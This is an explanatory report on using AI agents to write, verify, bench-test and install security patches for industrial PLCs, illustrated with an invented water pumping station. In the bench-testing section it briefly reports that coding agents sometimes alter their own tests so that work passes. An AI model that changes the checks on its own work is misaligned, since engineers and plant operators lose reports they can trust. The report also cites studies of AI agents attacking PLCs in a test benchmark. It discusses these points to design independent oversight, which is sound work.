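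In a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. For some of them, it first had to patch bugs it found. Lbath and colleagues count 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library. The proofs show, for example, that single-threaded test programs built for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

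Each of those limits would matter for a PLC. A similar proof for the station's web interface would rule out the overflow if it covered requests of up to 1,000 bytes, but would miss it if it covered only 200, because the field needs 256 characters to do any harm. The proof would also have to cover the PLC's own type of processor. A single-threaded proof doesn't show what happens when the web interface and the control program use the same memory at the same time. Firmware that has been proved unable to crash may also still fail to do its job, for example by rejecting every request.

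Mistakes can also occur where verified code meets unverified code. Lbath and colleagues note that verified systems have failed mostly at their unverified interfaces. In a PLC, these interfaces could include the network driver and the code that reads the input modules.

### Time and memory limits

The worst-case execution time of a piece of code is the longest it can take to run. On a PLC, the worst-case time for one full cycle has to stay below the watchdog limit, which is 100 milliseconds at the station.

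Engineers can measure or calculate the code's worst-case running time. Measurement gives the slowest run observed, but the true worst case may be slower. To calculate it, engineers add up the time for each instruction on the slowest path through the code, with a limit on how often each loop repeats. The result is safe but often too high, and the calculation needs a detailed model of the processor.

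For a small patch, the maker can often calculate just the time it adds. The check in the example uses `strlen`, which reads the whole field before the check can reject it, so an attacker can slow the check by sending a longer field. `strnlen(field, 256)` stops after 256 characters. Even at 100 nanoseconds per character, this would add only about 26 microseconds per request, a tiny part of a 20-millisecond cycle.

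A patch can cause trouble long before the watchdog reacts, because some control programs measure time by counting cycles. Suppose a program waits 30,000 cycles, or ten minutes at 20 milliseconds per cycle, before it restarts a hot motor. If a patch speeds up the firmware and shortens the cycle to 16 milliseconds, the motor restarts after eight minutes, when it may still be too hot.

The best-known attempt to combine security and timing checks with AI repair is quite limited. In *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, Abtahi and Azim (2025) had GPT-4 write small firmware tasks for FreeRTOS, an operating system for embedded devices. They ran the tasks in an emulator, sent them random inputs and scanned the code for errors. They then had GPT-4 fix the errors, with help from agents that specialised in threats, speed and compliance.

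| | GPT-4 alone | With the speed agent | With all three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed, out of those found | 67.3% | 68.1% | 92.4% |
| Slowest run | 12.8 ms | 8.4 ms | 8.6 ms |
| Variation between runs | 345 µs | 182 µs | 195 µs |

The speed agent made the firmware faster but hardly improved its security, which supports checking the two separately. The "worst-case execution time" of 8.6 milliseconds is only the slowest run observed in an emulator, which the researchers acknowledge cannot fully reproduce a real device's timing. The firmware was also new and simple. The study is therefore useful mainly as a design for a test loop, and is weak evidence that a patched PLC will stay within its timing limits.

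Memory limits are easier to check, at least in part. The firmware has to fit in the PLC's storage, and each task's temporary data has to fit in a fixed area called the stack. If an agent fixes an overflow by adding a 4-kilobyte work area to a task with a 2-kilobyte stack, it causes another overflow. The build tools can often detect this. They are less likely to detect that the new firmware stores its settings in a different order and so, after the restart, reads an old timer value as the tank's start level.

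### Proofs about the control program

It is usually easier to prove properties of control programs than of firmware. A control program has a fixed set of variables and repeats the same cycle, so a model checker can search its reachable states for one that breaks a stated rule. Dantas and colleagues built ESBMC-PLC+ to prove properties of PLC programs, and LLM4PLC also used a model checker on the code its language model generated.

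A rule for the station could require the program to command a pump to run within two cycles whenever the tank is below the start level and at least one pump is healthy. If the program can break this rule, the model checker produces a sequence of inputs that causes the violation. An agent can use that sequence to repair the program, much as it would use a proof of vulnerability.

Many searches stop after a set number of cycles. A search of 1,000 cycles covers only 20 seconds of the station's operation, so it would not reach the end of a ten-minute motor timer. Induction can avoid this limit. The tool proves that the rule holds at the start, and that if it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next. Together these show that the rule always holds, but the tool may fail to find the proof for a complicated program.

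A proof doesn't help if the rule being checked is wrong. For example, a model checker could correctly prove that the start level always stays within limits that are wrong for the tank. It may also report problems that could never happen, such as a tank emptying in one cycle, unless the engineer specifies how fast the level can change. PatchVerif, by Li, Shezan and colleagues, adds physical rules of this kind to check whether a patch changes behaviour only as expected. Tests against a simulated process can then show whether the assumptions are realistic.

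Equivalence checking avoids some of the work of writing rules. The tool looks for any inputs and stored values that make the old and new programs give different commands. For the line of structured text that limits the start level, it should find differences only when the operator screen sends a value below 1.5 or above 3 metres, and any other difference is unintended. The engineer then has to judge a short list of changes instead of writing down everything the station relies on. For this reason, equivalence checking is probably the most promising method for control programs, but there is little evidence yet on how well AI agents use it in real plants.

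### How many wrong patches get through

The rates in this example are invented. An agent proposes 10,000 patches, and 80% of them are right. A checker accepts 95% of the right patches and 15% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 7,600 right patches and 300 wrong ones, so 3.8% of the patches it accepts are wrong.

A second checker with the same error rates helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first checker's. It helps much less if the two share blind spots. Suppose it accepts 60% of the wrong patches that fooled the first checker, instead of 15%:

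| Checks | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Wrong share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| One | 7,600 | 300 | 3.8% |
| Two, independent | 7,220 | 45 | 0.6% |
| Two, with shared blind spots | 7,220 | 180 | 2.4% |

In both cases the second check also rejects 380 more right patches, which somebody has to review or write again.

Models that learned from similar code probably overlook similar mistakes. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three versions of a program written by language models gave only 0.43 of the gain that independent versions would have given. The benchmark tested programs rather than checkers, but checkers are likely to have the same problem. A maker should therefore combine different methods, such as a fuzzer and a solver, before paying for a second model to check the patch. An engineer who reads only the first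 model's explanation of the patch isn't an independent check either.

The share of accepted patches that are wrong also depends on how often the patch writer is right. If only 60% of the patches are right, close to the best score on *PatchBench*, the single checker accepts 5,700 right patches and 600 wrong ones, and that share rises to 9.5%.

Repair agents usually keep trying until a patch passes, which raises the chance of accepting a wrong one. Suppose a flaw is too hard for the agent, so that every patch it writes is wrong, and each has a 15% chance of passing the check. After ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is about 80%. Flaws this hard exist. Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 tasks and found 67 that none of the agents could solve. A maker should record how many attempts each patch took and give the flaw to an engineer after a few failures.

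## Testing the patch on a copy of the plant

The checks so far test the patched firmware by itself. At the station, it has to work with two pumps, a level gauge, an operator screen and settings entered years ago. The utility should therefore try the firmware on a copy of the station before loading it into the PLC that controls the town's supply.

### How a sound patch can upset a process

A patch can delay a signal without slowing the scan cycle. Suppose the control program stops a pump if the outlet pressure hasn't risen within three seconds of the start command. If the new firmware averages the pressure signal over a longer period, the reading may rise too late. The program then stops a healthy pump, starts a second one and stops that too.

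The PLC can also lose contact with older devices. Security patches often restrict which connections a device accepts, so the new firmware might refuse the outdated type that the operator screen uses. The pumps would keep running, but nobody at the screen could see the tank level or change the start level.

Other problems appear only after the restart. If the new firmware can't read the old version's saved settings, it may load the factory defaults, such as a start level of zero. The PLC may also lose the record that pump A is out of service and try to start it while a technician is working on it. A locked power switch should prevent an injury, but the tank gets no water until the program stops trying to start A.

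### Four kinds of copy

| Copy | What is real | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated controller | The PLC's software | Imitating the PLC's chips | Real timing, faulty ports, worn memory |
| Digital twin | Usually nothing | Building the model and keeping it current | Firmware faults, anything the model leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | The PLC and its firmware | A matching PLC, signal wiring, long test runs | Sensor noise, pump wear, devices missing from the bench |
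| Spare production unit | Everything | Idle equipment or lost production | The target's own settings and wiring, anything too dangerous to try |

This order of fidelity is rough, because an emulator copies the controller while a digital twin mainly copies the plant. A twin that models only the PLC's logic doesn't run the new firmware, so it can't reveal firmware faults, but it is more useful for testing changes to the control program or a set point. It can also run faster than real time, and *CoFacS* (2025) points out that virtual test beds allow scenarios too dangerous for physical ones.

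An owner can combine an emulator with a simulated plant. Udeshi, Raz and colleagues did this in *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). They ran OpenPLC, an open-source PLC program, unmodified on an emulated processor that controlled a generator in a simulated power grid. During the run, they added 20 megawatts of demand and recorded the grid's response alongside the controller's network traffic, disk use and requests to its operating system, so they could see what the software was doing as the process changed. But they did not compare the emulated controller with a physical one, and most PLC firmware is harder to emulate than OpenPLC, which runs on ordinary Linux computers.

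The best evidence on how much a real PLC adds comes from PLCBench, in which Zhou and colleagues also ran their attacking agents against a software PLC. All 60 of those attempts changed a value that mattered to the process, compared with 137 of 240 on the physical PLCs. Of the attempts that changed such a value, 50% caused lasting harm on the software PLC and 55% on the physical ones. The software PLC therefore seems to have been a poor guide to communication with physical PLCs but a reasonable guide to what happened once a value had changed. The comparison is imperfect because the software PLC used one common protocol and the physical ones used four.

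Researchers have already used hardware in the loop to test a PLC patch. *ICSPatch* (2022) describes a bench with a real WAGO PLC and a simulated desalination plant, based on a model validated against a plant in Saudi Arabia. The researchers attacked the control program at the simulation's 100th cycle, with and without the patch, and compared the flow of fresh water. In separate timing tests on 24 deliberately flawed programs, patching added 0.05 to 17.4 microseconds to each run, a negligible delay in a scan cycle.

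On such a bench, the PLC and the simulator have to stay synchronised. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a PLC connected to a nuclear plant simulator that advances in steps of 50 milliseconds. Its developers added synchronisation logic to prevent runaway control outputs, and accepted small differences between the PLC and the simulator. If the station's simulator used the same step, the station's PLC would read each value two or three times before the simulator updated it. This wouldn't matter for the tank level, which changes slowly, but the PLC could miss a short pressure surge when a pump starts.

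For a small utility, the spare production unit may be another pumping station with the same PLC. This costs little if the town has several stations and one can stand idle for a day. However, the stations may differ in settings or hardware revision, so a patch that works at one may still fail at the other.

### Checking the copy against the plant

Before using a copy to judge a patch, the owner should check that it behaves like the plant does now. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) sets out a method for network twins that also suits a PLC bench:

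1. Choose the measurements that matter and a tolerance for each.
2. Plan the same test for the real system and the copy, over the same period.
3. Decide in advance which runs count as failed and leave them out on both sides.
4. Collect the data with the same script and keep the raw output.
5. Compare the full spread of results and report whether each one is within its tolerance.

Step 5 matters because averages can hide rare delays. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) compares how a language model controls a physical heating rig and the rig's digital twin. Delays on the rig were longer and varied more. The heaters stayed on while the model worked out each new command, so the temperature moved away from the reading the model was using. A test on the twin alone would have overstated the controller's performance.

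The comparison also needs to be repeated. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) warns that digital twins lose accuracy as equipment wears or people reconfigure the process, and CISA lists drifting process models among the risks of using AI in OT. A worn pump at the station would fill the tank more slowly than the model predicts.

Even a well-matched copy provides only indirect evidence of how a patch will behave in the plant. None of the studies in this section reports how often patches that passed on a copy later failed in a plant, which is the figure an owner would most want.

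### An acceptance test for the station

The utility's best choice is probably hardware in the loop, with an identical PLC, a copy of the operator screen and a simulated tank and pumps. An acceptance test could then run as follows:

1. Record a week of normal operation at the station, including tank level, outlet pressure, pump commands, cycle times and the traffic between the PLC and the screen.
2. Have an engineer write down the limits before anyone runs the new firmware.
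3. Run the current firmware on the bench for 48 hours. If it breaks a limit, correct the bench or the limit and start again.
4. Install the patch exactly as the technician will at the station, and compare every setting before and after.
5. Run normal operation for another 48 hours, with the recorded water demand. Send the known attack several times while a simulated pump is running.
6. Start up and shut down with the tank low, half full and full.
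7. Cut the PLC's power at many different moments, including during a pump start and while the PLC is saving its settings.
8. Disconnect the screen, the router and the level gauge in turn, then reconnect them.
9. Compare the results with the limits from step 2. If any result is outside them, the patch fails.

Zhou and colleagues used a check similar to step 3. Before testing any agent, they ran each PLC and its simulated process for an hour without interference to make sure the process stayed out of the harmful state. They repeated the check whenever a relevant part of the setup changed.

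The following figures are invented, like the station:

| Measurement | Current firmware | Limit for the new firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Tank level in normal operation | 2.5 to 4.0 m | 2.3 to 4.1 m |
| Time to start the idle pump after a failure | 6 s | 8 s at most |
| Daily pump swap | On time, one pump at a time | Within 1 minute, one pump at a time |
| Average cycle time | 20 ms | 19.5 to 20.5 ms |
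| Longest cycle, including during an attack | 27 ms | 40 ms at most |
| Start level after a restart | 2.5 m | Exactly 2.5 m |

The limits for the tank level follow a method from *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026), a study of a simulated water treatment plant. *BALLAST* moves each of the plant's alarm limits 20% of the way towards the middle of the range, then further in by the error that its digital twin stays within 99% of the time. Suppose the station's alarms are at 2.0 and 4.4 metres. The middle is 3.2 metres, so 20% of the way is 24 centimetres. If the bench's error is 6 centimetres, each limit moves in by 30 centimetres in total, to 2.3 and 4.1 metres.

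Tank level alone would be a poor test because it changes slowly. A full tank holds 4 metres of water and lasts eight hours, so the level falls by half a metre an hour when no pump is running. If a pump failed to start at 2.5 metres, the level would take 24 minutes to reach the lower limit, while the limits on the pumps would reveal the fault in seconds. The cycle-time limit is tight because a timer that measures ten minutes by counting cycles would be off by 15 seconds if the cycle time changed by half a millisecond.

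The power cuts in step 7 need to be repeated many times because failed restarts may be rare. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues saw no safety violations in 50 runs, but note that the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the utility would need 299 successful restarts in a row to show that the failure rate is below 1%. At two minutes each, the restarts would take about ten hours, so a script could run them overnight.

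The whole test would take more than four days, because a real PLC can't run faster than real time. This is too slow if the flaw needs a fix within three days. But steps 1 to 3 don't depend on the patch, so the utility can finish them before the patch exists, which would leave about two and a half days of testing.

### Hospital equipment

The US health research agency ARPA-H is funding similar test environments for hospitals. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* describes a programme to build accurate digital twins of hospital equipment, tools that find flaws and develop defences, and a platform for managing fixes. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists ten teams and an initial commitment of up to $43 million. One team, at Northeastern University, has a budget of up to $19 million for twins of whole hospitals, covering thousands of devices.

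The programme has so far produced little evidence that would help a plant owner. The software company Galois reports a successful hackathon with nine other teams, on problems inspired by real hospitals, but gives no measurements. ARPA-H's descriptions cover goals and funding, not whether a twin can predict what a patch will do to a device.

Hospitals have the same basic problem as plants. Hodson (2026), in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*, says that critical updates to hospital equipment take an average of 491 days to apply, and that clinical staff delay updates because they fear disrupting their work.

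But a hospital needs a different kind of copy from the station's, which has to get water levels and pressures right. If a scanner stops, the effects depend on which patients are waiting and where staff can send them, so Siemens Healthineers plans to simulate patients and staff to find the best time for each update. A hospital can also often test one infusion pump on a bench while using another in its place, whereas the station has only one PLC. A good twin of an infusion pump could serve every hospital that owns that model, but the station's control program exists nowhere else.

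### What agents can do on the test bench

Agents can build part of the copy. *FacProcessTwin* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read a food manufacturer's process documents and link each step to live sensor data. The system took 5.2 minutes per process, versus 31.8 by hand, and correctly recovered 214 of 225 steps. The resulting live diagram of the process can't predict how the process will respond to a patch, and all 16 processes came from one manufacturer's document.

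The system leaves the choice to an operator when it can't determine which sensor belongs to a step. In a version without operator input, the model got 15 of 20 such cases wrong, including some where it had to choose between two temperature sensors on a steriliser. At the station, an agent could easily confuse the sensors of two identical pumps, and the bench would then test the wrong response to a pump failure.

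To predict the tank level, the bench needs equations for the water flowing in and out. An agent can write these, and *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that adjust a simulation's parameters over repeated runs. The language model itself shouldn't predict the level, because in the heating-rig study, a model's temperature predictions moved further from the equations' results the longer they ran.

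Agents are also well suited to generating test scenarios, such as a power cut during a pump swap at peak demand. *Change Management using Generative Modeling on Digital Twins* (2023) proposes a similar approach for office and internet-connected devices, using mainly inputs recorded in production and adding others generated by machine learning. After the tests, an agent can read days of recordings and suggest why two firmware versions behave differently. An ordinary program should check whether the results are within the limits, because it applies them the same way every time.

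In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) separated these jobs in a simulated mixing plant. Language models proposed ways to recover from faults, a simulation ran each proposal, and fixed rules approved it or sent it back. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. When the main pump was degraded, GPT-4o-mini often switched it on anyway and recovered in fewer than half of the runs that needed correction. Both models are small and old, so the design of the checks is more useful to an owner than the success rates.

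The separation matters most when an agent has also written the patch. Suppose the agent wrote the line of structured text that keeps the start level between 1.5 and 3 metres, but the real screen and level gauge both use centimetres. If the agent also writes the simulation, its simulated screen and gauge will use metres too, and the pump will start at 2.5 metres as it should. At the real station, the screen sends the same setting as 250 and the patch reduces it to 3, so the pump starts only when the tank is down to its last 3 centimetres. Pass criteria written by the same agent would contain the same mistake and miss the fault.

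More tests on the same simulation wouldn't help either. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) warns that several checks sharing a biased simulation may accept the same wrong evidence, and recommends calibrating against independent physical measurements. One recorded reading of "240" from the station's level gauge would have exposed the mistake.

*BALLAST* provides some evidence for the value of an independent check. Its digital twin blocks changes to the plant's network that it predicts would push the process outside its limits. When an attacker could tamper with 10% of the twin's training data, the twin let a harmful change through in 78.5% of trials. Adding checks on the balance of water entering and leaving each tank cut this to 12.1%. The researchers also tested the whole system on a simulator that shared no parameters with the twin.

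The utility can get much of this protection with little effort. An engineer should set the limits and store them where the agent that wrote the patch can't change them, since coding agents sometimes alter their own tests. The engineer should also check that the simulation reproduces recordings from the real station before anyone relies on it, and run the acceptance test on a deliberately faulty version of the patch, such as one that resets the start level after a power cut. If the faulty version passes, the test needs to be fixed before it is used on the real patch.

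## Installing a change in a running plant

After new firmware passes every bench test, the utility still has to load it onto the one PLC that runs the station. Loading takes about ten minutes. Most of the work is making sure the utility can get the station working again if the load fails.

### The installation, step by step

At the station, a careful installation could go like this:

1. The operations manager approves the change in writing, including the firmware version, the date and the readings that would make the technician undo it.
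2. The technician saves the control program, the settings and the current firmware, then restores them to the spare PLC on the bench to prove that the backup works.
3. The technician drives to the station, waits until the tank is full and switches both pumps to hand control, so that the restarting PLC cannot start one.
4. The technician checks the file's digital signature and the PLC's hardware revision, and loads the firmware.
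5. The technician compares every setting with the backup, returns the pumps to automatic control and watches a start, a stop and a changeover after a simulated pump failure.
6. The utility watches the station for 48 hours, which covers two daily pump swaps, and compares the readings with the limits from the acceptance test.
7. The manager signs off the change, or the technician reloads the old firmware and settings.

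The manager should decide beforehand when to abandon the installation, because people in the middle of a repair tend to try one more thing. With no pump running, the level in the tank falls half a metre an hour from its full 4 metres. The rule could be that if the PLC isn't controlling a pump properly when the level reaches 3 metres, after two hours, the technician runs a pump by hand and reloads the old firmware.

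Rolling back to the old version can fail too. Some devices refuse older firmware because an attacker could use it to bring back a known flaw. The new version may also have converted the saved settings to a format the old one can't read. The technician should therefore rehearse the rollback on the bench and bring the spare PLC in case the installation ruins the device, as happened in Forescout's test.

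An agent could prepare the approval form, compare the settings and watch the readings for 48 hours. It can't turn a hand switch, and someone has to be at this station anyway.

### Maintenance windows

Few plants can fill a tank and then stop for ten minutes to install a patch. A refinery or a paper mill stops for cleaning, inspection and replacement of worn parts, and patches have to fit around that work. *Save the Bruised Striver* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on patching PLCs while they run, puts the gap between maintenance periods at several months to years. A patch that arrives a week after one period ends has to wait almost the whole gap for the next.

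Maintenance windows cause a second problem, because staff make many changes in the same few days. If the plant malfunctions when it restarts, they may not know whether the new firmware, the new valve or the rewired sensor caused it. An agent that has the patches tested and the paperwork ready before the window opens would leave staff more time to install the patches one by one.

Good current figures on how long plants wait to install patches are scarce, and the largest measurement is old. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, tracked more than 100,000 internet-exposed devices and found that fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. Devices deep inside a plant could be patched more slowly because they are harder to reach, or faster if owners who leave controllers on the internet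 are also careless about patches. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) describes the same slow and uneven pattern in studies of industrial patching and attributes it partly to the variety of equipment.

Some of the delay comes before the owner has a patch to install. Many devices run on small operating systems such as FreeRTOS and Zephyr, and upgrading these typically takes three to six months, according to Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction*. AI agents could shorten that part. In *You Can't Patch a Running Plant*, the Cloud Security Alliance also expects AI to speed up the writing of patches, but not to make OT patching as fast as AI's discovery of flaws.

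### Management of change

Management of change comes from process safety and is older than cybersecurity. In 1974, a temporary bypass pipe failed at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, and the explosion killed 28 people. The plant had installed the pipe without a proper engineering check. Before anyone makes a change, chemical plants now require somebody to write down why it is needed, what it could affect and who approved it.

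For a patch, the most useful question in this review is what else depends on the part being changed. The engineer who maintains the station's PLC may not know that the billing office reads pumping hours from the PLC's status pages. An agent could search drawings, programs and network records for these dependencies far more thoroughly than a busy engineer could. But it could also write a fluent ten-page impact assessment that the reviewer signs without reading, so a short list of affected equipment, with evidence for each entry, would be better.

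Safety instrumented systems get stricter treatment because their failures stay hidden until the system is needed. If a patch breaks the function that shuts a reactor's feed valve, nobody sees a problem until the pressure rises and the valve stays open, whereas a fault in a station's pump control shows in the tank level within hours. After patching a safety system, the owner therefore has to test the whole function again, from sensor to valve, and usually has to stop the process or provide other protection during the test.

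Many owners leave a working safety system alone for years, often with good reason. The maker's safety certificate covers particular firmware versions, and a system with no network connection gives an attacker few ways to use a flaw. The car industry has a similar problem. Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2026) report in *Patchlings* that safety rules often require months of revalidation after a software update to a car's controllers.

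### The rules, and whether an automated change could meet them

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires for a patch | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443-2-3 (2015) | Owners and suppliers who adopt it, often by contract | Compatibility tests by the supplier, tests by the owner, a record of each patch's status | The decision to accept a risk |
| NIST SP 800-82, revision 3 (2023) | Guidance for any OT owner | Testing before installation, scheduling around operations, a way to recover | The judgment that side effects are acceptable |
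| NERC CIP-007-6 | Owners of higher-impact systems on the North American grid | A check for new patches every 35 days, then installation or a dated mitigation plan within another 35 | A manager's approval to extend a plan |
| NERC CIP-010-4 | The same owners | A record of the normal configuration, authorisation of changes to it, checks that security controls still work | The authorisation |
| IEC 61511-1 (2016, amended 2017) | Process plants with safety instrumented systems | Analysis of the effect on safety, authorisation, retesting, a safety assessment | Competent engineers and assessors |
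| OSHA 1910.119 | US sites with large amounts of hazardous chemicals | A written technical basis, the effects on safety, updated procedures, authorisation, training | The authorisation and the training |

These rules mostly govern what evidence a change needs and who can approve it, not who installs it. An agent could therefore install a patch and comply with most of them if a person with the right authority had approved the change, but none of the rules gives software that authority.

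The grid rules are the easiest to automate. An agent could check for patches every day instead of every 35 days, verify that a file came from the maker, and update the configuration record within the 30 days that CIP-010-4 allows. But if a patch comes out just after a check, CIP-007-6 lets the utility take 70 days to install it, while a US federal agency can have as little as three days. A mitigation plan can extend the utility's deadline much further. An agent that only keeps the utility compliant would therefore save paperwork without making the grid much safer.

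CIP-010-4 may allow a manager to approve a whole class of changes in advance, such as "any signed update to the operator screens that passes the bench test". The standard requires authorisation, and its examples of evidence involve an individual or group with the authority to give it. A utility should ask its auditor before relying on a standing approval. It should also check which versions of the standards apply, because in September 2025 the US energy regulator proposed approving successors to both standards that take account of virtual machines.

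The OSHA rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification. A plant would be wise to treat a firmware patch as a change and review it, even if the fix only adds one length check, because the firmware file usually contains other changes too.

The Environmental Protection Agency's rules require the same sort of review at a waterworks that holds at least 2,500 pounds of chlorine in one process. The invented pumping station holds no such chemicals and isn't on the grid operators' list, so none of these rules applies to it. The utility can still borrow the parts that make sense, such as a written approval and a tested way to undo the change.

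### Two updates that stopped things

On 7 March 2008, an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's control systems, and the new software synchronised data between the computer and that system. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety system responded to the missing data as if the cooling water had dropped and shut down the reactor, which stayed off for 48 hours. The *Washington Post* reported this in June 2008, based on the plant's report to the US nuclear regulator.

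The engineer didn't know that a restart on the business side would reset the control system. A rule that applied only to controllers would not have covered the change, because nobody was patching a controller. The safety system worked as intended, but the plant still lost two days of production.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon security software. The software supplied 20 values for a check, but the new file required a 21st, so the software read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed.

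CrowdStrike's August 2024 root cause analysis explains how the error got through. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never read it and the tests passed. The automatic validator was also wrongly built to expect the software to supply 21 values. CrowdStrike then sent the file everywhere at once. Customers who had chosen to run an older, proven version of the software received it too, because that setting didn't cover this kind of file.

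Withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Someone had to start many of them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. An owner should therefore check that any rollback plan works when the device can't reach the network. A plan to send the old firmware to the pumping station from the office wouldn't.

### Updating a few devices at a time

Some plants have two controllers for one process, with one on standby. The owner can update the standby, switch the process over to it, watch it for a while and then update the other. The process never stops, and until the second controller is updated, the owner can roll back by switching to it.

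Updating a pair of redundant controllers one at a time leaves the plant without a backup while either is restarting, and the two may fail to synchronise their data when their firmware differs. The method also can't reveal a fault that appears only when both run the new version. The pumping station can't use this method because it has two pumps but only one PLC.

A cheaper option keeps two copies of the software in one device and switches between them. Zhou, Hu and colleagues note that this takes twice the memory, which small devices often lack, and often requires a full restart. It makes rollback quicker, but the device still has to stop when the change is installed.

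An owner with many similar sites can install the patch in stages. Suppose the utility had 40 pumping stations and the new firmware failed at two of them because of a rare hardware revision. If the utility first patched three stations chosen at random, it would have about an 85% chance of seeing no failure. With ten stations, the chance would still be about 56%. A small first stage catches faults that affect nearly every installation, as CrowdStrike's did. To catch a rare fault, the utility should choose stations that differ from each other, including the one with the oldest hardware.

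Each stage also has to last long enough for faults to show, which takes a day for a fault in the daily pump swap and a month for one in a monthly report. An agent can watch all the updated stations at once and stop the roll-out when a reading goes outside its limits. This is a good use of automation because stopping early rarely does harm.

### Hot patching

A hot patch changes a device's code in memory while the device keeps running. Like a micropatch, it diverts the program to new code in unused memory. Large computer systems have used the technique for decades, but a PLC has little spare memory and must meet a deadline in every scan cycle.

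*ICSPatch* is the best-documented tool for patching a running control program. It targets PLCs that use Codesys, a runtime that at least 80 makers have adopted, and needs no source code. It works in six steps:

1. An engineer finds an input that crashes the control program on a second PLC that isn't connected to the process.
2. *ICSPatch* copies that PLC's memory and replays the scan cycle in a simulator.
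3. During the replay, it builds a graph of which instruction stored each value and which instruction later used it.
4. When an instruction breaks a rule, for example by writing outside the control program's own memory, the tool follows the graph back to where the program stored the bad value.
5. It writes a patch of 56 or 64 bytes to correct the value at that point, and replays the cycle with the patch in place.
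6. It copies the patch into empty memory on the running PLC and changes one instruction so that the program jumps to the patch and back.

It follows the graph back because the crash often happens in a shared function, such as one that copies memory. Other parts of the program use that function correctly, and changing it could break them.

Changing the running instruction takes less than half a microsecond. The tool blocks interruptions during that time so the control program can't run while the change is half finished. It also compares the live memory with the test PLC's and stops if they don't match. The whole deployment took about a quarter to a third of a second.

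In tests on two WAGO controllers, the PFC100 and the faster PFC200, *ICSPatch* located the flaw in all 44 test programs. It added less than 5 microseconds of delay in every case but one. The delay in that case was 17.4 microseconds, mostly because the attack input triggered extra work in the program itself.

The test programs were deliberately flawed, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large program from a real plant. A person also has to supply the correct limit for each value. An agent could suggest the limit, but it would need the plant's documents, as with the tank levels at the station. *ICSPatch* fixes only the first place where a flaw appears, and it checks whether a patch is safe to run but can't check whether it is correct.

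*ICSPatch* couldn't fix the flaw in the station's web interface because it is in the firmware. RLPatch, the tool from *Save the Bruised Striver*, patches firmware. It uses the maker's release notes and updated firmware to work out what changed. It then sets a breakpoint, which interrupts the processor at the faulty code, and diverts the program to a patch. RLPatch installs patches in the idle time at the end of a scan cycle.

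Zhou and colleagues used it to fix 20 real flaws in three Rockwell PLCs. Scan times rose by between 0.3% and 4.7%. On a test bed with a working gas pipeline, three attacks crashed the PLC and cut gas delivery by a third while they lasted. The researchers then patched the PLC while it was controlling the pipeline and repeated the attacks, which had no effect.

That is probably the strongest result for hot patching on industrial equipment, but the preparation is awkward. RLPatch's update handler has to be built into the firmware while the PLC is offline, so the owner needs a shutdown before the first hot patch. The tool connects through a debugging port that an intruder could also use, and the researchers acknowledge that the reverse engineering breaks the manufacturer's terms and voids the warranty.

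Later tools remove some of these obstacles:

| Tool | What it patches | Tested on | Patch survives a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ICSPatch* | Control programs | Two WAGO PLCs | No |
| RLPatch | PLC firmware | Three Rockwell PLCs | No |
| StackPatch | Small operating systems and libraries | Four development boards, one running as a PLC | No |
| Patchlings | Car controller firmware | One automotive board | Yes |

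StackPatch, from Zhou, Hu and colleagues, fixed 102 of 107 published flaws. The official patches for the other five contained dozens of separate edits, too many to redirect one by one. Most industrial devices need smaller fixes, such as the station's length check, as long as the maker keeps the security fix separate from the other changes in a release.

StackPatch rejects any patch that would take longer than the watchdog limit minus the scan time. At the station, where the longest cycle is 27 milliseconds and the watchdog limit is 100, a patch could add as much as 73 milliseconds. A patch that stretched a normal 20-millisecond cycle to 90 would therefore pass, despite far exceeding the 40 milliseconds in the acceptance test. StackPatch's own patches added only microseconds, but an owner should apply the plant's own acceptance limit.

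A patch stored only in memory is lost in a power cut, and the device restarts with its old flaw, which nobody may notice. Patchlings avoids this by storing patches permanently, without erasing the firmware. It also reserves time for patches in each task, and the task waits out any time they don't use, so its timing stays nearly the same after a patch. The maker has to build these reserves into the firmware. Liu and colleagues expect the method to suit industrial controllers, but they couldn't test it on them because many of these platforms are closed-source.

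Some hot patches can be generated automatically. Salehi and Pattabiraman (2024), in *AutoPatch*, derived them from official patches and tested the method on 62 real flaws. A patent from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, covers more of the process. *Systems and methods for real-time binary analysis with hot patching* (2025) includes building a profile of the physical operation, then generating, testing and installing patches while the PLC runs. MITRE's *LATCH* presents the resulting tool as a solution for systems where stopping is impractical or would add risk.

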